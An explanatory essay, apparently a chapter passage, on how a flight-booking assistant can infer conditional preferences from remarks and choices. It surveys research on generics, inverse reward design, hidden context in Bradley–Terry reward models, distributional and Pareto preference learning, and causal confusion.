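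Asking someone about a preference can also change it. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people often value an option more after choosing it, especially if their original preference was weak or uncertain. An assistant that asks a traveller about seats may therefore create a preference and then record it as one the traveller already had.

Stability doesn't require the person to understand their own choices, but it can't detect an error that occurs under every wording. The traveller who buys insurance after each crash would pass. It can also reject a real condition if the researcher varies something that matters. The polite dinner guest's choice changes with the number of apples in the basket, and a researcher who treats that number as irrelevant would mistake good manners for a framing effect.

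The case for asking for reasons is that preferences are more than urges. The philosopher Daniel Hausman, whose view Infante and colleagues discuss, considers them judgements that take into account everything the person thinks relevant, so it is natural to expect a reason when a preference changes. But people can be good at producing reasons for choices that something else influenced. In Simonson's experiment, students who expected classmates to evaluate their choices showed a larger attraction effect, so a demand for reasons could strengthen the decoy's effect. The test is also too strict for whims, since somebody who fancies a window seat for once shouldn't have to justify it.

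An assistant can use the tests together without asking many questions. It can check whether a preference has been stable using bookings it already has, and ask the traveller only about changes that remain unclear and would affect a costly or irreversible decision. If it still can't tell whether the traveller prefers Spirit at $200 or Delta at $230, it can show them both tickets and leave out the one at $260.

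## Inferring a general preference from one remark

An assistant that has just met a traveller may have only one remark to go on, such as "I like JetBlue", and must decide how broadly that preference applies. Language researchers have learned a good deal about how human listeners make that decision.

### Why speakers leave conditions out

*Logic and Conversation* (1975), by the philosopher Paul Grice, describes conversation as a cooperative activity in which speakers give as much information as the purpose requires, and no more. Suppose a booking page lists JetBlue at $220 and Delta at $200. The assistant would not need the words "when the prices are close", because the prices are already close. A traveller who added that condition would have no reason to stop there, and might also exclude flights that land at 3 a.m. or have two layovers.

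Listeners use the same principle to infer things the speaker did not say. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) gives the example "some of the apples are red". The sentence is literally true if all the apples are red, but most listeners conclude that some are not, since a speaker who meant "all" would have said so. By similar reasoning, a listener would conclude that this traveller has no price limit, since a traveller with one would have mentioned it.

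The traveller may therefore have not mentioned price because they have no limit, or because they think the limit is too obvious to mention. A listener has to use background knowledge to decide which is more likely. Almost everybody minds paying an extra $700, so silence about price is weak evidence that this traveller doesn't. Few people care whether a plane is a Boeing or an Airbus, so a traveller who did care would have more reason to say so.

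The purpose of the conversation also matters. If the assistant had asked for a rule to follow on every future trip, a cooperative traveller would probably have mentioned the price. The mistake is to treat an answer about one booking as if it were such a rule.

### How listeners read general statements

Psychologists have measured how far people extend general statements, mostly using generics, which are sentences like "ravens are black" that make a general claim without a word such as "all" or "most". People allow exceptions to some generics but not others. They accept "mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus", although fewer than 1% of mosquitoes do. They also accept "ducks lay eggs" but reject "ducks are female", although more ducks are female than lay eggs.

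Cimpian, Brandone and Gelman (2010) told people about invented animals. One group read a sentence such as "lorches have purple feathers" and estimated what percentage of lorches had them. Another group was told the percentage, which ranged from 10% to 90%, and judged whether the sentence was true. Cella, Marchak and colleagues (2022) report in *Generic Language for Social and Animal Kinds* that the first group's estimates averaged about 95%, while the percentages at which the second group accepted the sentence averaged about 70%. People accepted the sentences on modest evidence but took them to apply to almost all the animals.

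Cella and colleagues found the same gap with 112 adults. In a second experiment, with 213 adults, the gap was about as large for invented groups of people as for invented animals. If remarks about taste work the same way, a traveller could sincerely say "I like JetBlue" after choosing it on a fair number of trips, and a listener would infer that the traveller chooses it on nearly all trips.

Tessler and Goodman explain how this could happen by proposing that a listener takes a generic to mean that the true percentage is above an uncertain threshold. Suppose a listener thinks a traveller is equally likely to prefer JetBlue on 10%, 50% or 90% of trips, and considers every threshold from 0% to 100% equally likely. The remark is then nine times as likely to be true of the 90% traveller as of the 10% traveller. After hearing it, the listener assigns probabilities of about 7%, 33% and 60% to the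 three possibilities, and the expected share of trips rises from 50% to 71%.

The size of the gap is disputed, however, because of how Cimpian and colleagues scored the answers. Somebody who accepts a sentence at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% gets an average score of 50%, even though 10% was enough for them. In *Asymmetry Effects in Generic and Quantified Generalizations*, Reuter, Neufeld and Del Pinal instead asked people for the minimum percentage that would make a sentence true. In their first experiment, with 114 participants, the gap for generics was not statistically significant, but sentences with "most", "some", "usually" and "typically" all showed gaps of around ten points. In a second experiment, where the animals had dangerous features such as deadly feathers, all five kinds of sentence showed a significant gap.

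A listener may read too much into a traveller's remark that "I usually like JetBlue". Reuter and colleagues suggest that listeners think of the situations in which people typically use a sentence, rather than the weakest situation that would make it true. If a roommate texts "please get some apples, lemons and cookies", bringing home exactly one of each would meet the literal request but disappoint the roommate. Reuter and colleagues find Grice's principle less helpful here, because there is no obvious weaker word that a listener could have expected in place of "most".

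Interpreting a remark by its typical use is sensible and doesn't have to lead to overgeneralizing. Fares on the same route are often close, so a listener who assumes a typical booking will usually choose the right airline, but not when JetBlue costs $900.

The animal experiments concern what proportion of a species has a trait, so they are only indirect evidence about a person's tastes. "I like JetBlue" is closer to a habitual sentence such as "Bill smokes", which generalizes over occasions. *Communicating generalizations about events* presents a model and three experiments on when people accept such sentences. Their judgements depend on their prior expectations about how often such an event happens, and on how often they expect it to happen in future, not simply on how often it has happened. A remark like "I fly JetBlue" is therefore partly a prediction, and the traveller who makes it probably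 has in mind the fares they normally see.

### A speaker with two purposes

Lin and colleagues expressed this kind of reasoning as a formula for a booking assistant. In their original example, a user says "I'd like the JetBlue flight", and that flight is expensive. A system that looked only at the booking might guess that the user likes expensive JetBlue flights. But the user could have called it "the expensive flight" and didn't, which suggests that the airline mattered more. The system should stay unsure about price, since the user may still prefer cheap flights, all else equal.

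Their model assumes that speakers choose words for two purposes, to get the right flight now and to describe their tastes for later:

P(words | tastes, flights) = α × P_action(words | tastes, flights) + (1 − α) × P_reward(words | tastes)

The vertical bar means "given". P_action is the chance that somebody with these tastes, having picked the flight they like best, would use these words to lead a listener to it. P_reward is the chance that they would describe those tastes in these words, regardless of the flights on the page. The speaker's "nearsightedness", α, lies between 0 and 1. At α = 1 the speaker cares only about the current booking, and at α = 0 only about describing their tastes.

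The assistant then applies Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence:

P(tastes | words, flights) ∝ P(words | tastes, flights) × P(tastes)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The last term, called the prior, is what the assistant believed before the remark. The assistant's revised beliefs become the prior for the next remark.

For example, suppose an assistant thinks the traveller is equally likely to like JetBlue or expensive flights. Either kind of traveller would choose the same ticket and could identify it equally well as "the JetBlue flight" or "the expensive flight", so P_action is 0.5 for either phrase. When describing their tastes, a traveller would say "JetBlue" with probability 0.9 if they like JetBlue and 0.1 if they like expensive flights. At α = 0.5, the chance of hearing "the JetBlue flight" is therefore 0.70 in the first case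 and 0.30 in the second, so after hearing it the assistant is 70% confident that the traveller likes JetBlue. Its confidence would stay at 50% at α = 1 and rise to 90% at α = 0.

A second identical remark would raise the probability from 70% to 84%, because the remarks are independent in the model once the traveller's tastes are fixed. That increase may be too large if the traveller says "the JetBlue flight" each time only because it is the shortest way to identify the ticket.

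The same arithmetic can't reveal an unspoken price limit. When the fares are $20 apart, a traveller who would pay up to $50 extra for JetBlue may well use the same words as one who would pay any price. The remark then leaves their relative probabilities unchanged, so any reason to favour one over the other must come from the prior.

### The flight-booking game

To test the model, Lin and colleagues built a dataset called FlightPref from a game between pairs of online workers. One player was the customer and received eight secret weights representing their tastes, each chosen at random from −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. Four weights were for the airlines American, Delta, JetBlue and Southwest, and the others were for price, number of stops, length of the longest stop and how long before a meeting the flight arrived.

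Both players saw three flights, and the customer described the best one in words. In each of the next five rounds they saw three new flights, and the assistant could either guess the customer's favourite or ask for another description. A correct guess earned 25 points, a wrong one lost 100, and asking for another description lost 20. The customer therefore had a reason to give descriptions that would still be useful in later rounds.

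The players produced 2,568 remarks in 813 games. Some players described nearly all their tastes, while others wrote things like "i like the flight that is $64", which identifies a flight but reveals little about why the player wanted it. Lin and colleagues kept the 91 highest-scoring games for testing, so their results come from pairs who communicated unusually well.

After each remark, they used the model's estimate of the customer's tastes to pick a flight from each of 1,000 new sets of three. The table gives the percentage of sets in which that flight was the best one under the customer's true weights. Random guessing would score 33%.

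| What the system learned from | Correct choices on new flights |
|---|---|
| Only the flight that the words referred to (α = 1) | 52.8% |
| Only the words as a description of tastes (α = 0) | 57.8% |
| Both (α = 0.5) | 59.1% |
| Whichever of the first two did better in each round, chosen with hindsight | 62.9% |

Combining the two sources raised the score by only 1.3 percentage points over descriptions alone. For comparison, a system that knew three of the eight weights exactly and nothing about the others scored 60.2%. The last row is an oracle, since a real assistant can't know in advance which source will do better. "I like the cheap jetblue flight" could express a general taste for JetBlue or just distinguish one cheap flight from another, and even an assistant that always resolved this ambiguity correctly would gain less than four points.

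Accounting for what else the speaker could have said made a larger difference. Lin and colleagues also tried versions that inferred tastes directly from the words, without estimating how likely a speaker with each set of tastes would be to choose those words over others. These versions scored between five and seven points lower than the full model, which supports the idea that a listener should reason about the speaker's alternatives.

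Descriptions helped most when the system had heard only one or two remarks, because players tended to mention their strongest tastes first. Their later remarks repeated earlier ones, while each new choice of flight still gave information about all eight features. An assistant should therefore pay close attention to the wording of a traveller's first remark, but over a longer relationship it can learn more from what the traveller books.

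A system could score perfectly on FlightPref and still be unable to represent a conditional preference, because Lin and colleagues gave every customer an additive reward. Such a reward allows trade-offs between features but no interactions, so no customer could have liked JetBlue only on long flights. One player wrote "i prefer delta if affordable", which sounds like a condition, but under that player's assigned weights it could only mean that a high enough price outweighed the liking for Delta.

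The random weights also removed the background knowledge that human listeners rely on. A customer was as likely to enjoy high prices as to dislike them, and the model's prior matched this, but real travellers nearly always prefer to pay less. Lin and colleagues suggest studying people's real preferences and giving the model a natural prior, such as one that favours cheap flights. That would help with price, where most people want the same thing, but less with a traveller's private reason for avoiding JetBlue on business trips.

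### Treating an instruction as evidence about familiar situations

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues earlier applied similar reasoning to people who write reward functions. In their example, an engineer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. With only lawns and paths in mind, she writes a reward function that works well on them but includes no penalty for lava. A robot that follows the function literally drives straight through lava.

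Their method, inverse reward design, treats the written function as evidence about what the designer wants in the situations they had in mind. It assumes that designers tend to write functions that produce good behaviour there:

P(written reward | true reward, training environment) ∝ exp(β × expected true reward of the resulting behaviour)

The number β is larger for a more skilful designer. The robot uses Bayes' rule to infer the true reward from the written one. In an environment without lava, a designer who hates lava and a designer who doesn't mind it could write the same function and be equally happy with the result. The function therefore leaves the robot as uncertain as before about whether the designer minds lava.

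We can read the traveller's instruction "prefer JetBlue" the same way. Suppose the traveller wrote it after seeing only pages on which JetBlue cost up to $30 more than Delta. JetBlue might be worth an extra $40, $80 or $500 to them, and any of these values would lead to the same bookings on those pages. A careful assistant would follow the instruction on such pages but recognize that it doesn't know which to book when JetBlue costs $300 and Delta $200.

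Features that always occur together create a related uncertainty. If every JetBlue flight the traveller had seen also offered extra legroom, the instruction might be about legroom. In one of the experiments, two sensors gave matching readings for every kind of terrain in training but not for lava, which registered as grass on one and as the target on the other. The robot couldn't tell which sensor its reward should depend on, so it headed for the target that both sensors identified. Similarly, an assistant could look for a JetBlue flight with extra legroom before settling for only one of the two.

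A system that is uncertain about what the user wants still has to choose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had the robot draw several possible true rewards and choose the route with the best worst case. The result depends on the baseline, meaning the outcome that counts as zero. If JetBlue costs $300 and Delta costs $200, JetBlue's net advantage over Delta is −$60, −$20 or $400 under the three values above. If Delta counts as zero, JetBlue's worst case is −$60 and the assistant books Delta. If JetBlue counts as zero, Delta's worst case is −$400 and the assistant books JetBlue. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe this problem and found that the average outcome in the training environment was the best baseline in their tests, though they expected the right choice to vary with the situation.

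The experiments used small grid maps. The training maps had only dirt, grass and a target, while lava covered 5% of the test maps. The method avoided lava reliably when the robot had a separate feature for each terrain. It also helped when the robot had only raw sensor readings and no feature for lava. Every version did worse when a classifier first sorted each square into dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could label lava as the target. The tests used simulated designers, simple maps and additive rewards, so they show that the idea can work, but not that it works with real instructions.

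Caution can also make the robot miss good outcomes, because it avoids anything unfamiliar, including a giant pot of gold. An assistant with the same habit might turn down a free upgrade because no earlier page had offered one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be key, and a booking assistant can easily ask the traveller such questions. To know when to ask, however, it needs a record of the pages the traveller had seen, which the note "prefers JetBlue" does not contain.

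### Asking which features mattered

*Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun et al., 2024) proposed asking people for reasons along with choices. The system shows a person two options and asks which is better overall, which is better on each feature, and which features mattered to the decision. It treats any feature the person leaves out as irrelevant, and uses that assumption to create extra training data.

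Suppose the traveller chooses a nonstop JetBlue flight at $220 over a one-stop Delta flight at $200, and says that the airline and the stops mattered. The system swaps the two prices and adds a new comparison, in which JetBlue at $200 beats Delta at $220. More unmentioned features allow more swaps, and seven such features would yield up to 127 extra comparisons from one answer.

How safe this is depends on what "irrelevant" means. Peng and colleagues distinguish two readings. On the broad reading, an unmentioned feature never matters, so the system may give it any value. It could then add the comparison "JetBlue at $900 beats Delta at $200", which would put the original booking mistake into the training data. On the narrow reading, the feature didn't matter for the values in this particular choice, so the system may only swap those values. Peng and colleagues chose the narrow reading because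 it is more cautious.

This caution may be lost in training. Peng and colleagues used an additive reward model, which has one weight for price at every fare. Suppose its only data are the traveller's choice and the swapped version. JetBlue wins once when it costs $20 more and once when it costs $20 less, so the best-fitting weight on price is zero. Price then has no effect on the reward at $300 or at $900. Other comparisons in which the traveller mentions price would correct this, but the traveller's honest answer about a $20 gap would still push the weight toward zero.

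Peng and colleagues first tested the method with simulated users choosing mushrooms that varied in six features, such as colour and smell. It learned accurate rewards from fewer comparisons than training on choices alone, and the advantage was largest when only one feature mattered. They then took 20 sets of weights and the players' descriptions from FlightPref, and had the language model GPT-4 list the features each description made relevant. The method again did better than training on choices alone, even though the descriptions were untidy.

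In a study with 36 people, describing the important features did not make the task significantly slower or more frustrating than just choosing. This is weak evidence that the extra effort is small, because only 12 people answered each type of question. Participants could also look up which features mattered, because the researchers had given them the rewards. A traveller asked about their own tastes has to work out which features matter, and may not realize that price would matter if the fare were different.

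Peng and colleagues acknowledge that some preferences don't divide into features. Somebody may prefer a football to a basketball without caring about size, colour or bounce. For conditional preferences, "What would have changed your mind?" might be a more useful follow-up than "Which features mattered?" The traveller could answer "a much higher price" even if price had played no part in the choice.

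### Language models as listeners

These methods specify the listener's reasoning in advance. Lin and colleagues used a small language model, BERT, to connect words with flights and tastes, but a formula determined how the system updated its beliefs. An assistant built on a large language model can read "I like JetBlue" without such a formula, so researchers have to measure how broadly it interprets general statements.

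Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, made such a measurement using research conclusions like "statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events". They showed 18 conclusions from psychology and medicine to 432 people and to two models from 2025, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. Each conclusion appeared as a generic, in the past tense, or with a hedge such as "might". Participants rated how widely it applied, on a five-point scale from "only to the people studied" to "all people".

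Overall, the past tense lowered these ratings by 0.36 points compared with the generic, and hedges lowered them by 0.30. ChatGPT-5 rated the same generics 0.25 points broader than laypeople did, and DeepSeek-V3.1 rated them 0.53 points broader. Psychologists rated them 0.32 points narrower than laypeople did, and biomedical researchers rated them 0.48 points narrower. Experts in other subjects did not differ significantly from laypeople, so the narrower ratings seem to come from knowing the field rather than from education in general.

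Peters and colleagues also asked which wording would best report a typical positive result. Only 6% of people chose the bare generic, "XYZ is an effective treatment", compared with 52% of ChatGPT-5's responses. DeepSeek-V3.1's choices were closer to people's, and it most often chose "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment". An assistant that saves notes faces a similar choice. If it writes "prefers JetBlue" instead of "chose JetBlue when it cost $20 more", it turns one event into a generic that it may later read more broadly than the traveller would.

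The results for medical findings may not apply to airline preferences. The models may have rated some conclusions as broad because they had plenty of information about the subject, such as statins, rather than because of the wording. The study didn't measure how familiar each finding was. To test a booking assistant directly, researchers could give it one remark about JetBlue, vary the fares, and compare when it switches to Delta with when the traveller does.

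## What a reward model learns when the condition is missing from its data

A booking assistant that serves a traveller for years can learn from hundreds of choices instead of one remark. Suppose its records show which airline the traveller picked but not the fares. The traveller took JetBlue in the 70% of comparisons where the fares were close, and Delta in the other 30%. The Bradley–Terry model fits these records by scoring JetBlue ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85 higher than Delta. That difference implies a 70% chance of choosing JetBlue, which matches the data exactly.

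The prediction is accurate, but many of the bookings are wrong. The assistant books whichever airline scores higher, so it always books JetBlue and gets 30% of trips wrong. If fares change so that only 30% of trips have close prices, it gets 70% wrong. Booking JetBlue on a random 70% of trips would be worse on the original mix, with 42% of bookings wrong (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7). Always booking JetBlue is the best the assistant can do on that mix without using fares, and a million more records of the same kind would not help.

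### Hidden context and the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study hidden context, the influences on people's judgements that a reward model can't see. They write a person's utility as u(a, z), where a is the option and z is the hidden context. The reward model has to give each option a single score, and the data show it only how often one option beats another:

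p(a, b) = share of contexts z in which u(a, z) > u(b, z), counting ties as half.

The context z could be the fare, the day of the week, the person judging or the instructions they were following. It could also be a momentary lapse of attention, so the definition covers ordinary noise.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley–Terry training ranks options by their average win rate against the alternatives, a voting rule called the Borda count. This follows because training settles on the scores that best fit the data, and at those scores each option's predicted wins add up to its actual wins. If JetBlue scores higher than Delta, the model predicts that JetBlue beats Delta more than half the time and beats any third airline more often than Delta does. JetBlue's predicted total is therefore higher than Delta's, so its actual total must be higher too.

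The theorem assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair and a reward model that can give any option any score. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out that real developers have sparse data and a reward function with a limited form, so the rule their models follow is less clear.

A win rate doesn't measure how much each win matters. Suppose option A is better than B by 1 point in 60% of contexts and worse by 10 points in the other 40%. The reward model scores A higher by ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41, so the system picks A, although A is worse on average by 3.4 points (0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 10). Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families. Most of them would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to mention the grants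 less. This helps the majority slightly but may leave some low-income students unable to afford college.

The rule can also go wrong when the majority favours the right option in every pair:

| Option | Points | Average points | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 in 60% of contexts, otherwise 0 | 6.0 | 60% |
| B | 3 in 90% of contexts, otherwise 1 | 2.8 | 65% |
| C | Always 2 | 2.0 | 25% |

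If A beats both B and C in 60% of contexts and B beats C in 90%, the Borda count ranks B first. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the method's known faults, since it can pass over an option that beats every other one head to head.

Win rates and average utility give the same ranking if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every option independently. Fares can easily break this condition, for example when Delta always costs $200 and only JetBlue's fare changes. Average utility gives more weight to people with extreme preferences, which helps the low-income students but could be dangerous elsewhere, so it isn't always the better target. For a single traveller, both rules have the same defect, since each picks the same airline for every trip.

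An option's win rate also depends on what it competes against. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) extends the Borda result to direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. In one example, two equally common types of user judge three answers. One type gives them 6, 1 and 4 points, and the other gives them 3, 9 and 4. When the third answer makes up 2% of the answers in the data, DPO ranks the second answer above the first. At 4%, it ranks the first above the second, although the users' preferences are the same. In the same way, adding more Spirit tickets to the training data could reverse an assistant's ranking of JetBlue and Delta. Unlike a decoy, the added tickets would change only the learned scores, not the traveller's choices.

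Shirali and colleagues found the same sensitivity in a Pew survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They estimated rewards for Republicans, Democrats and everyone else. The Borda count ranked the third of the four answers first, though it was no group's favourite, and a modest change in the mix of alternatives changed the winner.

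No algorithm can recover average utility from these comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this with two cases in which Delta is always worth 0. In the first, JetBlue is worth 3 in half of all contexts and −1 in the rest, an average of 1. In the second, it is worth 1 in half and −3 in the rest, an average of −1. JetBlue wins half the comparisons in both cases, so the data are identical even though the correct ranking is reversed. Asking each person several times doesn't remove the problem. For a given number of repeats, *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) constructs two populations whose answers follow the same pattern but whose average-utility rankings are opposite.

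### Learning a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which gives each option a spread of possible scores. One version learns a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each option and assumes a bell curve. The chance that somebody prefers a to b is then

Φ( (μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Another version divides the probability among ten evenly spaced scores. The spread represents variation from hidden context, not uncertainty from having too few examples, so it need not shrink as the data grow.

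They measure hidden context across a whole dataset by calculating r², the share of variation in scores that the visible features account for. A lower r² means hidden context matters more.

The researchers tested the method on a public dataset from Anthropic in which people compared chatbot answers. In half the comparisons, people chose the more helpful answer, and in the other half, the less harmful one. A reward model trained on all the comparisons isn't given the instruction that applied to each one. In the first attempt, though, the models could infer the standard from the prompt, because most prompts in the harmlessness half were attempts to elicit bad behaviour. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel half the data by the opposite standard, so the experiment has more hidden context than the original dataset.

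The table shows how often each reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on "jailbreak" prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. It also shows how often the model agreed with people about which answer to a harmless prompt was more helpful. The cautious versions rate each answer by the bottom 1% of its score distribution instead of its mean score.

| Reward model | Training data | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
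|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Bell curve | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Bell curve, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten scores | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten scores, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Learning a spread did not help by itself, since both new models did worse than the standard one when judged by their means. The improvement came from cautious scoring, which marks down answers with a wide spread. A harmful answer to a jailbreak prompt is often helpful, so its spread is wide because the standards of helpfulness and harmlessness disagree about it.

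The r² of the bell-curve model was 0.89 on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data and 0.53 on both together. For the ten-score model, the figures were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. With both models, the lower r² on the combined data revealed the mixture. But the bell-curve model scored 0.53 on the combined data, and the ten-score model scored the same on the harmlessness data alone, so a developer would learn little from a single r² with nothing to compare it with.

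In the traveller's case, the assistant could infer from a wide spread on JetBlue that something is missing from the records, but not that the missing thing is the fare, or whether the fares are close today. If JetBlue's spread is wide and Delta's is narrow, a cautious assistant would book Delta every time. It would never pay $100 too much, but it would make the wrong booking on 70% of trips. Caution worked for jailbreaks because one kind of mistake was much worse than the other.

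Knowing the spread of scores for each extra separately also doesn't show which scores go together. Suppose business travellers value lounge access and a flexible fare at 1 point each and an extra bag at 0, while holidaymakers value only the bag, at 1 point. If the groups are equally large, all three extras have the same spread, half at 1 and half at 0. A package with the lounge and the flexible fare gives business travellers 2 points and holidaymakers 0, while one with the flexible fare and the bag gives everybody 1 point. The separate spreads can't distinguish these packages. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proves that, in a model where scores follow a bell curve, one can't learn which scores rise and fall together from choices between two options, but one can from choices of the best of three.

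### Learning several reward functions

Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, keep the scores together by learning a set of complete reward functions, which should include a good one for each hidden group. They treat every comparison as a separate goal and call a reward function Pareto-optimal if no other function gets all the same comparisons right and at least one more. They prove that if people's answers contain no noise, the best behaviour for each group is Pareto-optimal, so a search for Pareto-optimal candidates should find it.

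The search starts with random candidates and puts the comparisons in a random order. It removes the candidates that get the first comparison wrong, then those that get the next one wrong, and so on until one candidate remains or the comparisons run out. If every remaining candidate fails a comparison, the search skips that comparison. It repeats this with new random orders, then makes small random changes to the winners and starts again.

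In the flight records without fares, JetBlue beats Delta in 70% of comparisons. The first of these comparisons in the random order eliminates every candidate that favours the losing airline. About 70% of the candidates in the final set would therefore favour JetBlue and 30% would favour Delta, whereas ordinary training produces one reward model that favours JetBlue.

In a small artificial test with two hidden groups, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues could use a few comparisons from each group to pick a reward function that suited it, while a Bayesian method served only one group. On the jailbreak test, their set of reward functions scored the harmful answer higher 17.6% of the time when they averaged the scores and 15.0% when they used the lowest tenth, with about 66% accuracy on helpfulness. These results are much better than those of the other methods without caution, and close to the best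 cautious result.

The assumption of noiseless answers matters because a reward function that fits a mistaken click can also be Pareto-optimal. Someone also has to choose a reward function from the Pareto-optimal set. A few comparisons are enough to make that choice if a person always belongs to the same group. But the traveller moves between "groups" whenever the fares change, so the assistant would have one reward function for JetBlue and another for Delta without knowing which to use today.

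### Different people, different conditions and noise

A 70% win rate for JetBlue over Delta could arise in several ways. Perhaps 70% of travellers always choose JetBlue and the rest always choose Delta, in which case an assistant should learn each person's taste. Perhaps every traveller chooses JetBlue when the fares are close, which happens on 70% of trips, and Delta otherwise. The assistant should then find the missing condition. Or perhaps every traveller picks JetBlue 70% of the time whatever the fares, and the assistant should average out the noise.

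Saravanan, Salla and Kota (*What Does Disagreement Mean?*, 2026) prove that anonymous choices between two options can't separate lasting differences between people from noise. They propose asking the same person the same question again. In their model, the rate at which two people disagree, minus the rate at which one person disagrees with themselves, depends only on lasting differences.

Repeating the question on another trip would identify the case in which travellers differ, but would not separate a hidden fare from noise. That takes a repeat with the fares held fixed:

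| Source of the 70% | Two travellers, separate trips | One traveller, two trips | One traveller, same fares twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different people | Disagree 42% of the time | Never disagrees | Never disagrees |
| Different conditions | Disagree 42% of the time | Disagrees 42% of the time | Never disagrees |
| Noise | Disagree 42% of the time | Disagrees 42% of the time | Disagrees 42% of the time |

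A researcher who doesn't suspect that fares matter wouldn't know to hold them fixed, so the last column is harder to obtain than it looks. People may also remember their earlier answer and repeat it, which would make noise look like a firm preference.

Some apparent disagreement comes from people who had no preference and chose only because the form required it. Saravanan and colleagues show that letting people abstain reveals how common this is. In their simulations, a system needed both repeats and abstentions to decide reliably whether to average, personalize or ask. They generated the data from their own model, so the results confirm the mathematics but don't show how often each source of disagreement occurs among real annotators.

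*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) focuses on differences between people. If 51% of users prefer one answer and 49% another, always giving the majority's answer disappoints 49% of users every time, while mixing the answers in proportion disappoints everybody about half the time. The paper's reward model learns features that all users share and a set of weights for each user. Learning those weights requires data that shows which comparisons came from the same person. The model would distinguish a traveller who prefers JetBlue from one who prefers Delta, but if the fares were missing, it would still average one traveller's preferences across cheap and expensive trips.

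Their analysis also gives a reason against asking people twice. For a fixed number of comparisons, their bound on the error is lowest when each comparison comes from a different person, because more answers from the same people can't make up for having sampled too few people. Saravanan and colleagues suggest collecting repeat answers for only a small part of the data, which seems a sensible compromise.

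### A condition that never varies in the data

Recording the fares doesn't help if they never vary. Suppose JetBlue cost exactly $20 more than Delta on every page, and the traveller chose it 82% of the time. Any reward function that gives JetBlue a lead of 1.5 at that gap fits perfectly. Four of them are:

| Reward function | Points for JetBlue | Points per extra dollar | Chance of JetBlue at a $20 gap | At a $100 gap |
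|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes JetBlue, ignores price | 1.5 | 0 | 82% | 82% |
| JetBlue is worth $50 | 2.5 | −0.05 | 82% | 8% |
| JetBlue is worth $35 | 3.5 | −0.10 | 82% | Under 1% |
| Likes expensive tickets | 0.004 | +0.075 | 82% | Over 99% |

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that Bradley–Terry training finds the closest available match to people's choices on the pairs in the comparison data, with more weight on pairs that appear often. If nobody compared JetBlue at $300 with Delta at $200, the guarantee doesn't cover that choice.

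Inverse reward design would keep all four possibilities open, but ordinary training settles on one. Machine learning commonly favours small weights, on the theory that simple explanations generalize better. The last reward function in the table has the smallest weights (by the sum of their squares) of all those that fit these records. The fares differ by 20 units and the airline by only one, so a tiny weight on price explains every choice. The simplest rule in this sense is that the traveller enjoys paying more, and the assistant would apply it most confidently at $900.

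Researchers call this kind of error causal confusion, meaning that a learner relies on a feature that merely accompanies what people care about. An early systematic study was Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They trained reward models on 52,326 simulated comparisons of robot behaviour, then trained robots to maximize the learned reward. The reward models judged new comparisons well, but the robots usually failed, and robots trained on the true reward did not:

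| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, nearly all the examples showed the spoon approaching the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to reward moving the spoon further in that direction rather than bringing it closer to the mouth, so the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head. Both rules reward the same movements while the spoon is in front of the face. The new comparisons came from the same kind of examples as the training data, so the accuracy figures did not reveal the error.

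Tien and colleagues also hid a relevant feature, information about the food, from the reward model. Success at feeding fell from 97% to 4%, because the robot spilled the food before bringing the spoon to the mouth. A robot trained on the true reward also lacked this information but succeeded 99% of the time, so hiding the feature impaired reward learning rather than the robot's ability to do the task.

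Scratching is the closest of the three tasks to a conditional preference. Contact with the arm counted as a scratch only if it was far enough from the previous contact and not too forceful. The reward model had all this information but failed to combine it, even with more data and a larger network. It improved greatly once the researchers added one feature recording whether a scratch had occurred. They suspected that the model had learned simpler patterns instead of a rule in which each feature matters only in a particular context. The experiments are several years old and used small networks and simulated judgements, so they show how the failure works but not how often it occurs in current systems.

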